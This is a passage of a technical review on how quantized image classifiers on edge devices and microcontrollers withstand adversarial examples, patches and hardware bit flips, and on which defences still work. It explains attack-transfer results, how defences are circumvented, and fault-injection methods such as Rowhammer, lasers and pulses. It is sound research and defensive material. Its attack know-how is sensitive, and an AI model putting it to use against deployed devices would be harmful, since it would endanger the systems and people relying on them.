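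A value of 1 means the transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one. The values for attacks between full precision and INT8, in both directions, ranged from 0.979 to 0.997. The cosine similarity of the gradients was at least 0.996. Quantization-aware training, which the researchers tested on one of the networks, gave nearly the same results as post-training quantization, probably because they started it from the trained full-precision network.

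Direct attacks also worked about equally well on both versions. PGD lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 57.4% in both versions to 22.8% at full precision and 22.6% in INT8. Both results are below the 25% expected from random guessing, so a small difference in robustness might not show. The other network's accuracy stayed well above 25% under attack, and its two versions were also close, at 42.4% and 42.1%.

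Rehman and Shafique simulated the INT8 arithmetic to compute gradients, then ran the quantized models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with a graphics processor. The models' answers on the board matched the simulation on 95% to 98% of inputs. The board still ran some layers in 32-bit arithmetic, and the study covers one dataset. Even so, the near-perfect gradient alignment it reports is hard to reconcile with Costa and Pinto's finding that full-precision and INT8 gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.00 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and the person detector.

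Costa and Pinto's gradient similarity of 0.00 is doubtful as a general measure of misalignment. They found the same value for the 16-bit versions, yet PGD examples built on the full-precision CIFAR-10 classifier worked just as well on its 16-bit version at every budget. That would be very unlikely if the gradients were at right angles. Zero gradients, which have no direction to compare, may explain part of the result. For the coffee model, the similarity was 0.99.

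The choice of attack explains much of the poor transfer in Costa and Pinto's tests. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, cut accuracy by 81.7 points on the full-precision CIFAR-10 classifier but by only 9.1 on the INT8 version. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that can use the whole perturbation budget, cut accuracy by 81.2 and 77.7 points respectively. A perturbation that only just crosses the original model's decision boundary fails if the boundary moves slightly, but one that goes further past it usually still works.

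Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues, in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, saw a similar dependence in networks they converted to 8-bit after training. On CIFAR-10, 90% of adversarial examples with sharp changes to a few pixels also fooled the quantized network, compared with 52% of those with subtler changes.

They also looked at images for which a verification tool had found no successful perturbation of the full-precision network within a fixed search area. For 98.6% to 99.7% of these images, the quantized network also correctly classified every perturbed version the tool tried. This is good evidence that quantization introduced few new weaknesses among those inputs, but it doesn't prove that the quantized network is robust, because the tool didn't search for perturbations aimed at that network.

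### An attack specific to quantized hardware?

The substitute-model attack by Huckelberry and colleagues, described earlier, cut the accuracy of an INT8 CIFAR-10 classifier from 85.3% to 38.0%. The substitutes agreed with the classifier on about 83% of images, close enough for many of the attacks to transfer.

The paper's results for full-precision models don't support its claim that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost.

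| Model and attack | INT8 | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, PGD | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, FGSM | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Person detector, PGD | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Person detector, FGSM | 12.7 | 11.0 |

PGD cut the full-precision CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, almost as far as it cut the INT8 version's. On the person detector, PGD did slightly more damage to the full-precision version, and FGSM to the INT8 version. Huckelberry and colleagues say the attacks transferred equally well to both versions on CIFAR-10, and attribute the small differences on the person detector to randomness in the attacks.

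The case that the substitute attack is specific to quantized hardware rests on a comparison with other attacks. The substitute attack beat the grey-box attacks against the INT8 classifier but lost to some of them against the full-precision one. However, it performed about the same on both classifiers. Its ranking changed because masking in the INT8 model weakened the grey-box attacks, including ZOO and the Square Attack. The comparison therefore shows a weakness in those attacks rather than in quantized hardware.

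The comparison also mixes perturbation sizes. The substitute attack could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the pixel-limited Square Attack could change each by up to 0.01. The Square Attack that limited the perturbation's overall length changed some pixels by as much as 0.22. The grey-box and black-box figures came from Costa and Pinto, who trained their own, somewhat more accurate copies of the models.

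The comparison also omits Costa and Pinto's transferred attacks. One of them, a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that keeps the largest change to any pixel small, reduced the INT8 CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 5.6% with changes of about 0.01. Accuracy in Huckelberry and colleagues' test was 38.0%, but their attacker doesn't have the full-precision original, which Costa and Pinto's attack requires.

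The substitute attack's main advantage is that it requires few queries. Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that, on the slowest of their three boards, the Square Attack would take 68 to 136 hours, while collecting the substitute's training data would take 3.4 hours. Once an attacker has the substitute, attacking another image requires no more queries. Someone with access to a device for an afternoon could use this method, whether or not the model is quantized.

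The person detector's loss was small, 12.7 points at most, more likely because the substitutes were poor than because the detector is hard to fool. Huckelberry and colleagues' substitutes for it were only 70% to 72% accurate, while the detector itself reached about 86%. They suggest that a model with only two answers has a simpler boundary, and that an attacker has to push an image further to cross it. But when Costa and Pinto attacked their own INT8 person detector with AutoAttack examples built on the full-precision original, its accuracy fell to 2.2%.

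### Visible patches

Someone standing in front of a camera can hold up a printed pattern but can't adjust every pixel by a few brightness levels. Researchers study this threat with adversarial patches, which change a small area of the image as much as the attacker likes. The rounding in quantization is unlikely to erase such large changes.

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made patches on 32-bit networks and tested them on quantized versions. On CIFAR-10, a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, about 3.5% of the image, succeeded against the image classifier ResNet-20 87% of the time at 32 bits, 84% at 8 bits and 74% at 2 bits. The patch didn't need precise placement. On the larger ResNet-56 at 8 bits, shifting it by 18 pixels in each direction lowered its success rate only from 83% to 81%.

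Patches lost much more of their effectiveness on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger and more varied photographs, than on CIFAR-10, where Guesmi and colleagues report a modest decline. Against the classifier Inception-v3, their success rate fell from 89% at 32 bits to 60% at 8 bits and 51% at 2 bits. Two INT8 versions of another network, Swin-S, showed similar drops, from 92% to 62% and from 93% to 64%. Guesmi and colleagues rightly emphasise that the patches remain effective, but on ImageNet their success rate fell by about 30 points at 8 bits.

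The gradients that Guesmi and colleagues compared help explain why patches transfer better than faint changes to the whole image. At 8 bits, the gradients for patches had a cosine similarity of 0.28 with those of the 32-bit model, and the similarity for PGD was lower. Both are far below the 0.99 and above that Rehman and Shafique measured. Guesmi and colleagues used quantization-aware training, which may have moved their networks further from the original than a simple conversion would.

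The patches were designed for the 32-bit networks, so the lower success on ImageNet shows that some didn't transfer to the quantized ones. An attacker who designs a patch for the quantized network might do better. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) also finds that patch success declines only gradually with fewer bits. Against networks with an existing defence called PBAT, patches succeeded 51% of the time at 32 bits, 47% at 8 bits and 40% at 2 bits.

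These patches were digital, not printed, but the results still make it unwise to count on 8-bit rounding as protection.

### Which robustness is real?

One argument for real robustness is that quantization moves images further from the decision boundary. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, offer a geometric model of this. They assume that a network with more precise weights can divide the space of possible inputs into smaller regions, one class to each, so that a typical image lies closer to an edge. For q-bit weights and n input values, the model gives an average distance of about

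1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2))

The distance halves with each extra bit. In tests on handwritten digits, networks with fewer bits resisted stronger attacks better, while networks with more bits did better against very weak ones. Gorsline and colleagues call the crossover point the critical attack strength. They saw little change above 10 bits, although the formula predicts that the distance keeps halving. They also used only FGSM, the one-step attack, and note that gradient masking may explain some of the resistance.

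Other studies measure how much an attack has to change an image before it succeeds. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024), from Fraunhofer FOKUS, tests networks with 1 to 16 bits. The Carlini-Wagner and Boundary attacks still had high success rates, but they needed larger changes on quantized networks, which the paper describes as a degree of robustness.

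Costa and Pinto found the same with the Boundary Attack and drew the same conclusion. The average length of its perturbations on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.19 at full precision to 1.38 in INT8. Yet their transferred Carlini-Wagner examples, with an average length of 0.26, fooled the same INT8 model on nearly every image. Much smaller perturbations therefore existed, but the Boundary Attack did not find them. Its longer perturbations show that the search became harder, but are weak evidence of how far the images were from the boundary.

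Bernhard and colleagues' direct Carlini-Wagner attacks support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, successful perturbations had an average length of 0.58 at full precision and between 0.55 and 0.60 with 2 to 4 bits. Only fooling the 1-bit network required noticeably larger perturbations, averaging 0.78, and that network was also the one that lost 10 points of clean accuracy.

INT8 models converted from a full-precision original appear robust mostly because the attacks are weak. Quantization gives some protection against perturbations that barely fool the original, but an attacker can overcome it by changing the image a little more. Separately trained networks with very few bits are harder to fool for an attacker who has only a full-precision model. That protection depends on keeping the attacker away from the device. SPSA examples from the full-precision network left 23% to 38% accuracy on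 networks with 2 to 4 bits, while direct SPSA attacks reduced it to zero.

A model that resists attacks may not resist ordinary disturbances. *Recti-Q* (2026) finds that post-training quantization can make a model worse at handling corrupted images even when its accuracy on clean ones stays high.

Testing only with weak attacks can make a model seem much more robust than it is. A developer who tested Costa and Pinto's INT8 CIFAR-10 classifier only with a direct ZOO attack would report 87.5% accuracy, the same as with no attack. The transferred Carlini-Wagner attack reduces the same model's accuracy to 5.6%. The lower figure is the relevant one for security because an attacker can choose the most effective attack.

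## Which defences against altered inputs still work on a small quantized model?

A defence adds computation either during training or every time the model runs. Training takes place on large computers, so a defence that only changes the weights doesn't increase the memory or time the device needs. A defence that cleans each image or runs extra networks has to share the small chip's memory and processing time with the model.

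| Defence | How it works | Extra cost on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | None |
| Defensive quantization, Jacobian regularization | Make the network respond less sharply to small changes | None |
| QADT-R | Trains on adversarial patches at several bit-widths | None |
| Recti-Q | Adds a small correction to the last layer of a quantized network | 6 to 750 KB of weights in published tests, and very little time |
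| Feature Squeezing | Smooths the image and reduces its range of colours | An image filter for every input |
| Pixel Defend | Redraws the image with a second network | More than 2 million extra parameters |
| Bit-width ensemble | Combines the answers of networks with different precisions | Several networks for every input |
| Random precision | Picks a precision at random for each input | Support for several bit-widths |

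### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average error L on the training images. Adversarial training instead minimises the error under the worst perturbation within the budget:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct class of image x, and E is the average over the training set. For each batch of images, the developer runs an attack such as PGD (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images (the outer minimum). With seven PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training, because each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network.

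No practical method finds the exact worst-case perturbation of each training input for a large network, so adversarial training teaches the network to resist only the kinds of perturbation that the attack used in training finds. The network also usually loses some accuracy on clean images. In Costa and Pinto's tests, adversarial training with PGD lowered the INT8 CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy from 87.5% to 81.8% and the person detector's from 91.0% to 78.5%.

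### Quantizing an adversarially trained network

Rounding the weights too coarsely after training can remove the robustness a network gained in training. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, trained networks in three ways, then cut the weights to 3 bits and left the activations at full precision. Their preferred method, feedback learning, creates extra training examples that push the decision boundary away from the training images. The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10.

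| Training | Clean, 32-bit | Clean, 3-bit | PGD, 32-bit | PGD, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 47.9 | 2.2 | 11.1 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 19.8 | 66.8 | 17.9 |
| Feedback learning | 93.8 | 90.1 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

The adversarially trained network also lost most of its accuracy on clean images, so rounding damaged the whole classifier, not just its resistance to attack. The contrast was sharper on handwritten digits, where clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 42.7% with adversarial training but only from 99.2% to 99.0% with ordinary training.

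To explain this, Song and colleagues separate the effects of the attack and the rounding on one layer. If an attacker changes the layer's input x by Δx and rounding changes its weights W by ΔW, the output changes by

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

The term WΔx comes from the attack and ΔWx from the rounding. The paper drops the last term, ΔWΔx, which comes from both, on the grounds that it is much smaller. Adversarial training prepares the network for WΔx but not for ΔWx. The paper measures the rounding term by the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch an input. In the last layer of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this factor was above 2, higher than in the other two networks. But in the earlier layers it was lower than in the feedback-learning network, which survived rounding well, so the explanation depends heavily on the last layer.

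Costa and Pinto conclude that a defence that works at full precision also works after conversion to 16 or 8 bits. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier scored 82.2% on clean images at full precision and 81.8% in INT8. On a symmetric grid, rounding to 8 bits changes a weight by at most 1/254 of the largest weight, while rounding to 3 bits can change it by up to a sixth. A developer who goes below 8 bits therefore can't rely on their conclusion.

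Including the rounding in adversarial training might help, but the evidence conflicts. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, adversarially trained networks under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.03 kept 74.5% accuracy at full precision, 68.6% with quantization-aware training, and 62.9% when quantized after training. Song and colleagues found that adding quantization-aware training made adversarial training worse, but they don't give figures. The PGD results may be too favourable. A network with quantization-aware training but no adversarial training kept 52.6% under the same attack, against 3.2% for its full-precision counterpart, which suggests gradient masking.

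Feedback learning preserved accuracy but gave almost no protection against PGD. Song and colleagues therefore applied a nonlinear function to the weights of the last few layers, which they describe as a form of gradient masking. This raised the 3-bit network's accuracy under PGD from 5.9% to 86.9%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack still cut accuracy to 23.1%. Accuracy was 90.7% under direct FGSM and 51.7% under strong FGSM examples made on another model, although the two FGSM tests may have used different perturbation budgets. An attacker could therefore avoid most of the added protection by choosing another attack.

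### Limiting how errors grow

Another approach limits how much each layer enlarges the attacker's change and the network's own rounding errors. If every layer multiplies an incoming error by at most k and adds a new rounding error of at most r, then after ten layers the attacker's change has been multiplied by at most k¹⁰, and the rounding errors have reached at most r(k¹⁰ − 1)/(k − 1). These limits are 6.2 and 26r when k = 1.2, but only 0.35 and 6.5r when k = 0.9.

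A layer's Lipschitz constant is the smallest k for which the output never changes by more than k times the change in the input. Lin, Gan and Han's method, defensive quantization, limits this constant during quantization-aware training by adding a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each layer, where W is the layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the layer preserves the length of its inputs, so that errors neither grow nor shrink. According to Costa and Pinto, Lin and colleagues also showed that combining the method with adversarial training or Feature Squeezing can improve robustness further.

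Song and colleagues tried to reproduce defensive quantization and got weaker results than Lin and colleagues had reported. They also found that its penalty required too much computation for deep and wide networks. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, computing WᵀW takes a billion multiplications. This matters less for microcontrollers, because their networks are small and the developer computes the penalty during training, not on the device.

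Jacobian regularization controls the sensitivity of the whole network at once. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of slopes that shows how much each of the network's raw scores changes when each input value changes. A small perturbation δ changes the scores by about J(x)δ, so the developer adds the squared slopes to the training error:

L(θ, x, y) + λ‖J(x)‖²

A larger λ makes the network flatter around the training images but usually lowers its accuracy somewhat. The penalty applies only to the slopes around those images, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits the slope for every possible input.

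At very low bit-widths, the slopes also predict the network's behaviour poorly. Training has to use the straight-through estimator, so it penalises the slopes as if there were no rounding. But a 2-bit activation has only four values, so a tiny change that crosses a rounding threshold moves it by a third of its range, however small the penalised slope is. Flat slopes weaken gradient attacks, so a developer needs to test the network's robustness with adversarial examples transferred from other models and with attacks that don't use gradients.

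### Six defences on microcontroller models

Costa and Pinto tested four training methods and two ways of cleaning the input on their microcontroller models. Defensive Distillation trains a second network on the softened class probabilities of a first. Ensemble adversarial training uses adversarial examples made on other networks. The other two training methods are adversarial training with PGD and Sinkhorn, a variant that also brings the network's internal representations of clean and altered images closer together.

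The table shows the INT8 models' accuracy (%) on adversarial examples made at full precision. It omits Sinkhorn training because the results were close to those of PGD training, though slightly better overall.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Coffee, Carlini-Wagner | Coffee, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
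| Defensive Distillation | 82.6 | 5.0 | 65.7 | 5.0 | 91.8 |
| PGD adversarial training | 81.8 | 18.0 | 73.2 | 29.5 | 76.9 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 85.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Feature Squeezing | 83.0 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Pixel Defend | 84.9 | 58.6 | 55.2 | – | – |

Feature Squeezing had the best result on CIFAR-10, 71.4%, but its test was easier. For the training methods, Costa and Pinto made new adversarial examples on each retrained full-precision network. For Feature Squeezing and Pixel Defend, they reused examples made for the undefended network. An attacker who knows about Feature Squeezing can account for it by computing gradients through the smoothing and ignoring the rounding of colours. The 71.4% therefore applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

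Feature Squeezing also failed on the coffee images, where the Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average length of 2.42, compared with 0.26 on CIFAR-10. Much of that difference comes from the coffee images being bigger, and the change per pixel was only about a third larger. Costa and Pinto suggest that smoothing fails when an attack alters many neighbouring pixels. But the number of altered pixels can't be the whole explanation, because this attack also altered essentially every pixel in the CIFAR-10 images.

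The filter's results on the person detector are hard to interpret because clean accuracy rose from 91.0% to 96.6%, which is surprising for a filter that removes detail.

The good AutoAttack results for adversarial training apply to very faint perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged less than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or little more than one brightness step out of 255, whereas many robustness tests allow eight steps. The adversarially trained INT8 classifier was only 18.0% accurate on Carlini-Wagner examples, which had changes of about 0.01 on the undefended network.

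Adversarial training forces an attacker to make bigger changes. DeepFool's minimal perturbations had an average length of 0.42 against the adversarially trained full-precision classifier, compared with 0.08 against the original. The larger perturbations also remained more effective after rounding. They left the defended INT8 classifier with 43.4% accuracy, while the smaller ones left the undefended INT8 classifier with 78.4%. Comparing only these accuracies would wrongly suggest that the defence had made the model weaker.

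Adversarial training had a similar effect against the black-box attack GeoDA. The attack cut the INT8 classifier's accuracy to 13.0% with or without adversarial training, but the defence raised the average length of the perturbations from 2.08 to 5.12. Spread evenly over the image, the longer perturbation would change each pixel value by about 24 brightness steps instead of about 10, which a person is more likely to notice.

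Defensive Distillation protected well against AutoAttack but not at all against Carlini-Wagner, which needed perturbations no larger than before. Distillation also barely moved the CIFAR-10 decision boundary, whose distance from the inputs, as estimated with DeepFool, rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. The good AutoAttack result is probably due to gradient masking.

None of the training methods adds work on the device. Feature Squeezing can reduce colours with a simple bit shift, but its smoothing step takes more work, so Costa and Pinto consider it practical only on microcontrollers with a signal-processing or floating-point unit. They report no timings. Averaging each 3-by-3 block of a 96-by-96 colour image takes about 250,000 additions, far fewer than the millions of multiplications in most image classifiers. Feature Squeezing can also flag suspicious images by comparing the model's outputs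 with and without the filter, which requires running the model twice.

Pixel Defend is too large for the STM32F746. It needs a second network with more than 2 million parameters, which would take over 2 MB even at 8 bits, twice the chip's flash storage. Feature Squeezing also gave better results than Pixel Defend in most of the tests. For chips with a signal-processing unit, Costa and Pinto suggest combining Feature Squeezing with PGD or Sinkhorn training, which is sensible, but they didn't test the combination.

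### Training against patches

Training on faint perturbations doesn't prepare a network for a visible patch, so PBAT trains on images with adversarial patches. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, PBAT reduced the success rate of 8-by-8-pixel patches against a full-precision network from 88% to 40%. Quantizing the trained network raised the rate to 45%. Patches made at 4 bits, a precision not used in PBAT training, succeeded 75% of the time against the quantized network.

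QADT-R, the paper's own method, varies the precision during training to avoid this weakness. Each training step has three parts:

1. It picks bit-widths for the weights and activations at random from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2.
2. It makes patches on the network at the chosen precision and places them on training images, with both the patch and the image rounded to b bits: x_adv = Q_b(x)·(1 − M) + Q_b(p)·M. Here p is the patch, Q_b is the rounding, and M is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere.
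3. It adds random noise to the gradients, which is meant to make the network's gradients less consistent between precisions and so less useful to an attacker.

The next table gives results for 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10. "New patches" have shapes, sizes or precisions that were not used in training.

| Defence | Success of familiar patches (%) | Success of new patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PBAT | 46.7 | 73.7 |
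| Random precision | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| QADT-R | 24.2 | 26.7 |

QADT-R has a large advantage on new patches and needs no extra computation on the device. Most of the benefit seems to come from making patches at low precision. In a separate test, leaving out this step raised the patch success rate at 8 bits from 26.5% to 36.8%, while leaving out the gradient noise raised it only to 29.4%.

The paper's results for QADT-R are inconsistent at low precision. In the main comparison, the success rate of patch attacks falls from 28.5% at 32 bits to 19.3% at 2 bits, but in the test of separate components it rises from 24.8% to 31.3%. The two sets of results are close at 8 bits, so the benefit there looks more dependable. The paper also reports a loss of clean accuracy of less than 2%, but its CIFAR-10 network lost 3.5 percentage points at 8 bits, from 87.8% to 84.3%.

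No test used a patch designed to defeat QADT-R. An attacker who knew about the defence could train a copy of the defended network and optimise one patch against it at several precisions. Testing such a patch matters more than another comparison with standard patches, because part of the defence is meant to disrupt gradients.

### Combining or switching precisions

Using several precisions could be a defence if a perturbation made for one precision fails at another. EMPIR, by Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan, combines networks of different precisions. Double-Win Quant, the random-precision defence in the table above, trains one network at many precisions and picks a precision at random for each input, so the attacker can't know which version will run.

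An ensemble of 8-, 4- and 2-bit copies of a network takes 1.75 times the storage of the 8-bit copy alone and needs three runs for every input. Switching between precisions needs only one run per input and can use one set of stored weights, but the software has to support each precision. Costa and Pinto note that TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers offers only 8 and 16 bits. A developer could imitate 4-bit weights inside 8-bit storage, but the model would be no smaller or faster.

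Both defences depend on attacks transferring poorly between precisions. They can help when the versions have different gradients, as in the separately trained low-bit networks that Bernhard and colleagues studied, but can't do much when the versions are simple conversions of one network. Rehman and Shafique found that attacks kept at least 98% of their direct effect when transferred between full precision and INT8.

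Patches also transfer well, and random precision gave almost no protection against them. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, patches succeeded 82% of the time against the 8-bit network with random precision, while smaller patches succeeded 83% of the time against an ordinary 8-bit network of nearly the same design.

An attacker who expects several precisions can look for a single perturbation that works on all of them. If B is the set of precisions and L_b is the error at precision b, the attacker maximises the average error:

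max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} (1/|B|) Σ_{b∈B} L_b(x + δ, y)

The same approach works on an ensemble, because the attacker can treat the ensemble as one larger network. This takes more computation than attacking one version and may need a larger perturbation, but the attacker doesn't have to guess which precision will run.

Random switching can even help an attacker who gets several attempts. Suppose a perturbation fools the model at 30% of the precisions. A face-recognition lock that tries ten camera frames, each at a new random precision, would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of accepting the wrong person at least once. Requiring most of the frames to agree would reduce this risk, but the lock would take longer to open.

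These defences therefore need to be tested with attacks designed for them. Song and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around seven of nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Those seven relied on hiding or distorting gradients.

### Noise, poor contrast and unfamiliar images

Noise, blur and bad weather also degrade images from cameras on robots and cars. Defences against attacks sometimes help with these disturbances too. In Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, adversarial training raised a full-precision network's accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 21.4% to 70.3%, but accuracy fell to 15.6% when the network was rounded to 3 bits. The network with feedback learning kept 72.4%, although it had almost no resistance to PGD.

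*Recti-Q* offers a way to restore the natural robustness that a network loses in post-training quantization, without retraining it. Its main tests use DeiT-s, an image classifier, with 4-bit weights. On clean ImageNet photographs, quantization lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, from 79.9% to 78.9%. The drop was larger on ImageNet-C, a version of the benchmark with artificially degraded images. The table shows accuracy (%) at the highest level of degradation.

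| Degradation | Full precision | 4-bit | 4-bit with Recti-Q | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contrast | 39.5 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 48% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.2 | 28.9 | 29.3 | 10% |
| Shot noise | 30.4 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 9% |
| Impulse noise | 32.8 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 7% |

The repair leaves the quantized network frozen and trains a small adapter for its last layer. If u is the list of features that reaches this layer and W_q is the layer's quantized weight matrix, the new scores are

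z = W_q u + (α/r)·B·A·u

A reduces the features to r numbers, B turns them into a correction for each class's score, and α sets the correction's strength. B starts at zero, so the network initially gives the same answers as it did without the adapter. For ImageNet, the adapter trained for five passes over 5% of the original training images, none of them degraded. The adapter can also learn to imitate the full-precision network, but this isn't always necessary.

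The repair worked fairly well for contrast and hardly at all for noise. An adapter at the last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so it can't restore information that earlier layers have lost. The effect of using fewer bits supports this explanation. The next table shows results averaged over the four kinds of degradation.

| DeiT-s weights | Clean accuracy | Average on degraded images | With Recti-Q |
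|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 79.9 | 34.0 | – |
| 4-bit | 78.9 | 29.5 | 30.4 |
| 3-bit | 73.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| 2-bit | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Going from 4 to 3 bits lowered accuracy by 5 points on clean images but by 17 on degraded ones. A developer who tested only on clean images might accept the 3-bit version without seeing the larger drop.

The paper's largest improvement was on another classifier, ResNet50, whose accuracy on impulse noise rose from 19.7% to 27.0% with the adapter. The gain must come mainly from the extra training of the last layer rather than from repairing quantization damage, because quantization had lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.15 points. It had also shrunk the model only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, so most of the weights can't have been reduced to 4 bits.

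The same problem affects tests on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A smaller classifier, DeiT-t, scored 73.1% on cartoons at full precision, 71.7% at 4 bits and 73.3% with the adapter. The tests didn't include a full-precision network with the same adapter, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from undoing quantization. DeiT-s recovered only 1.2 of the 4.0 points it had lost on sketches.

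The reported ImageNet-C results cover contrast and noise but not blur, snow or fog, and the tests used image collections rather than working robots. The adapters are still small enough to try. On PACS, which has only seven classes, the smallest adapter took 6 KB and recovered 0.8 points on sketches. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the DeiT-s adapter took about 340 KB. A robot could download either quickly, but the larger one would fill a third of the flash storage on a typical microcontroller.

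## How much damage can a few flipped bits do to a quantized model?

A flipped bit in a model's stored numbers changes the network itself, so it can affect every input until the device reloads the model, whereas an adversarial example changes one input. Quantization limits how far one flip can move a weight. But most quantized models keep a few numbers at 32 bits, and a single flip in one of those can make a good classifier lose most of its accuracy.

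### How bits flip

A memory cell stores a bit as electrical charge or voltage, and a strong enough disturbance can flip it. A charged particle, such as one from cosmic rays, frees electrons as it crosses the silicon. If enough of these electrons collect in one cell, the bit flips, but the cell works normally again after the next write.

Ageing acts more slowly. Flash memory traps charge behind an insulating layer, and the charge leaks away over years, faster in hot devices and after many rewrites. Transistors also switch more slowly as they age. Low voltage slows them too, so a circuit may not finish a calculation before the chip uses the result. It also makes working memory cells hold their state less reliably. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) lists lowered voltage among the ways researchers cause faults in reprogrammable chips, but warns that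 the fault rates don't carry over directly to finished commercial chips.

Attackers can also cause flips. Phones and larger computers store a model in DRAM while it runs. DRAM is a type of memory whose cells are tiny capacitors that need regular recharging. Repeatedly accessing one row of cells makes neighbouring rows leak charge faster, and some cells there may lose their bit before the next recharge. This effect is called Rowhammer. The attacker only has to run an ordinary program on the same machine, and doesn't need permission to write to the victim's memory. Smaller cells have made the attack easier. According to figures in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024), the number of accesses needed fell from 139,000 on older DDR3 chips to 4,800 on newer LPDDR4 chips, a low-power type common in phones.

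Lasers and electromagnetic pulses require physical access to the device. An infrared laser frees electrons in the silicon much as a particle does, but the attacker must first open the chip's package. A pulse induces currents in the chip's wiring and can work through a closed package. *DeepLaser* (2018) compares the precision of the common methods: changes to the voltage or clock disturb the sequence of instructions, pulses can target a region of memory, and lasers can flip a single bit.

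### Three flips worked through

Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement. In an 8-bit number, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.05 becomes the integer 5. Flipping the top bit gives 5 − 128 = −123, which represents a weight of −1.23. This changes the weight by 1.28, the most any single flip can. Flipping the lowest bit changes it by 0.01.

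A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a number e, and 23 fraction bits m. Its value is

(−1)^s · 1.m · 2^(e − 127)

For 0.5, the exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping its top bit adds 128 and makes it 254, so the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Almost every trained weight is small enough to have a 0 in this position. In a full-precision person detector, Abumandour found only 13 exceptions among 221,794 parameters.

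The third case is a 32-bit integer bias. An input scale of 0.02 and a weight scale of 0.01 give the bias a scale of 0.0002, so a bias of 0.1 is stored as the integer 500. Flipping bit 30, the one below the sign bit, changes that integer by 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, which moves the bias by about 215,000.

The layer clips a value that large to the top of its output grid. If the grid covers 0 to 5.1, the affected channel outputs 5.1 at every position in every image. Flipping a less significant bit can do the same. In this example, 17 of the bias's 32 bits are each worth more than 5.1, enough to move an output from one end of its range to the other. The effect of a wrong weight depends on its input. A weight error of 1.28 changes the output by 0.64 when the input is 0.5, but doesn't change it when the input is 0, which is common after ReLU.

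### Random damage

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random bit flips in INT8 and full-precision weights. Flipping 100 random weight bits in an INT8 version of ResNet-18, an image classifier, lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. At full precision, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to make the network fail. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) found that 99% of single flips in quantized weights caused no observable loss of accuracy.

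Full-precision models vary in how easily bit flips damage them. Abumandour looked for parameters in which flipping a single bit could remove at least a tenth of the model's accuracy. Such parameters made up 10% of the total in the person detector and 65% in a network that detects faulty machines by sound.

Integer formats also help against heavier damage, but less reliably. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, loaded image classifiers onto a memory chip in pieces of up to 4 MB and hit each piece with one electromagnetic pulse. They then read the piece back and ran the damaged network on another computer. The pulses changed 6% to 8% of the bits in every format. The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet, where random guessing scores 0.1%.

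| Network and format | Undamaged | First piece hit | Middle piece hit | Last piece hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit float | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11, INT8 | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
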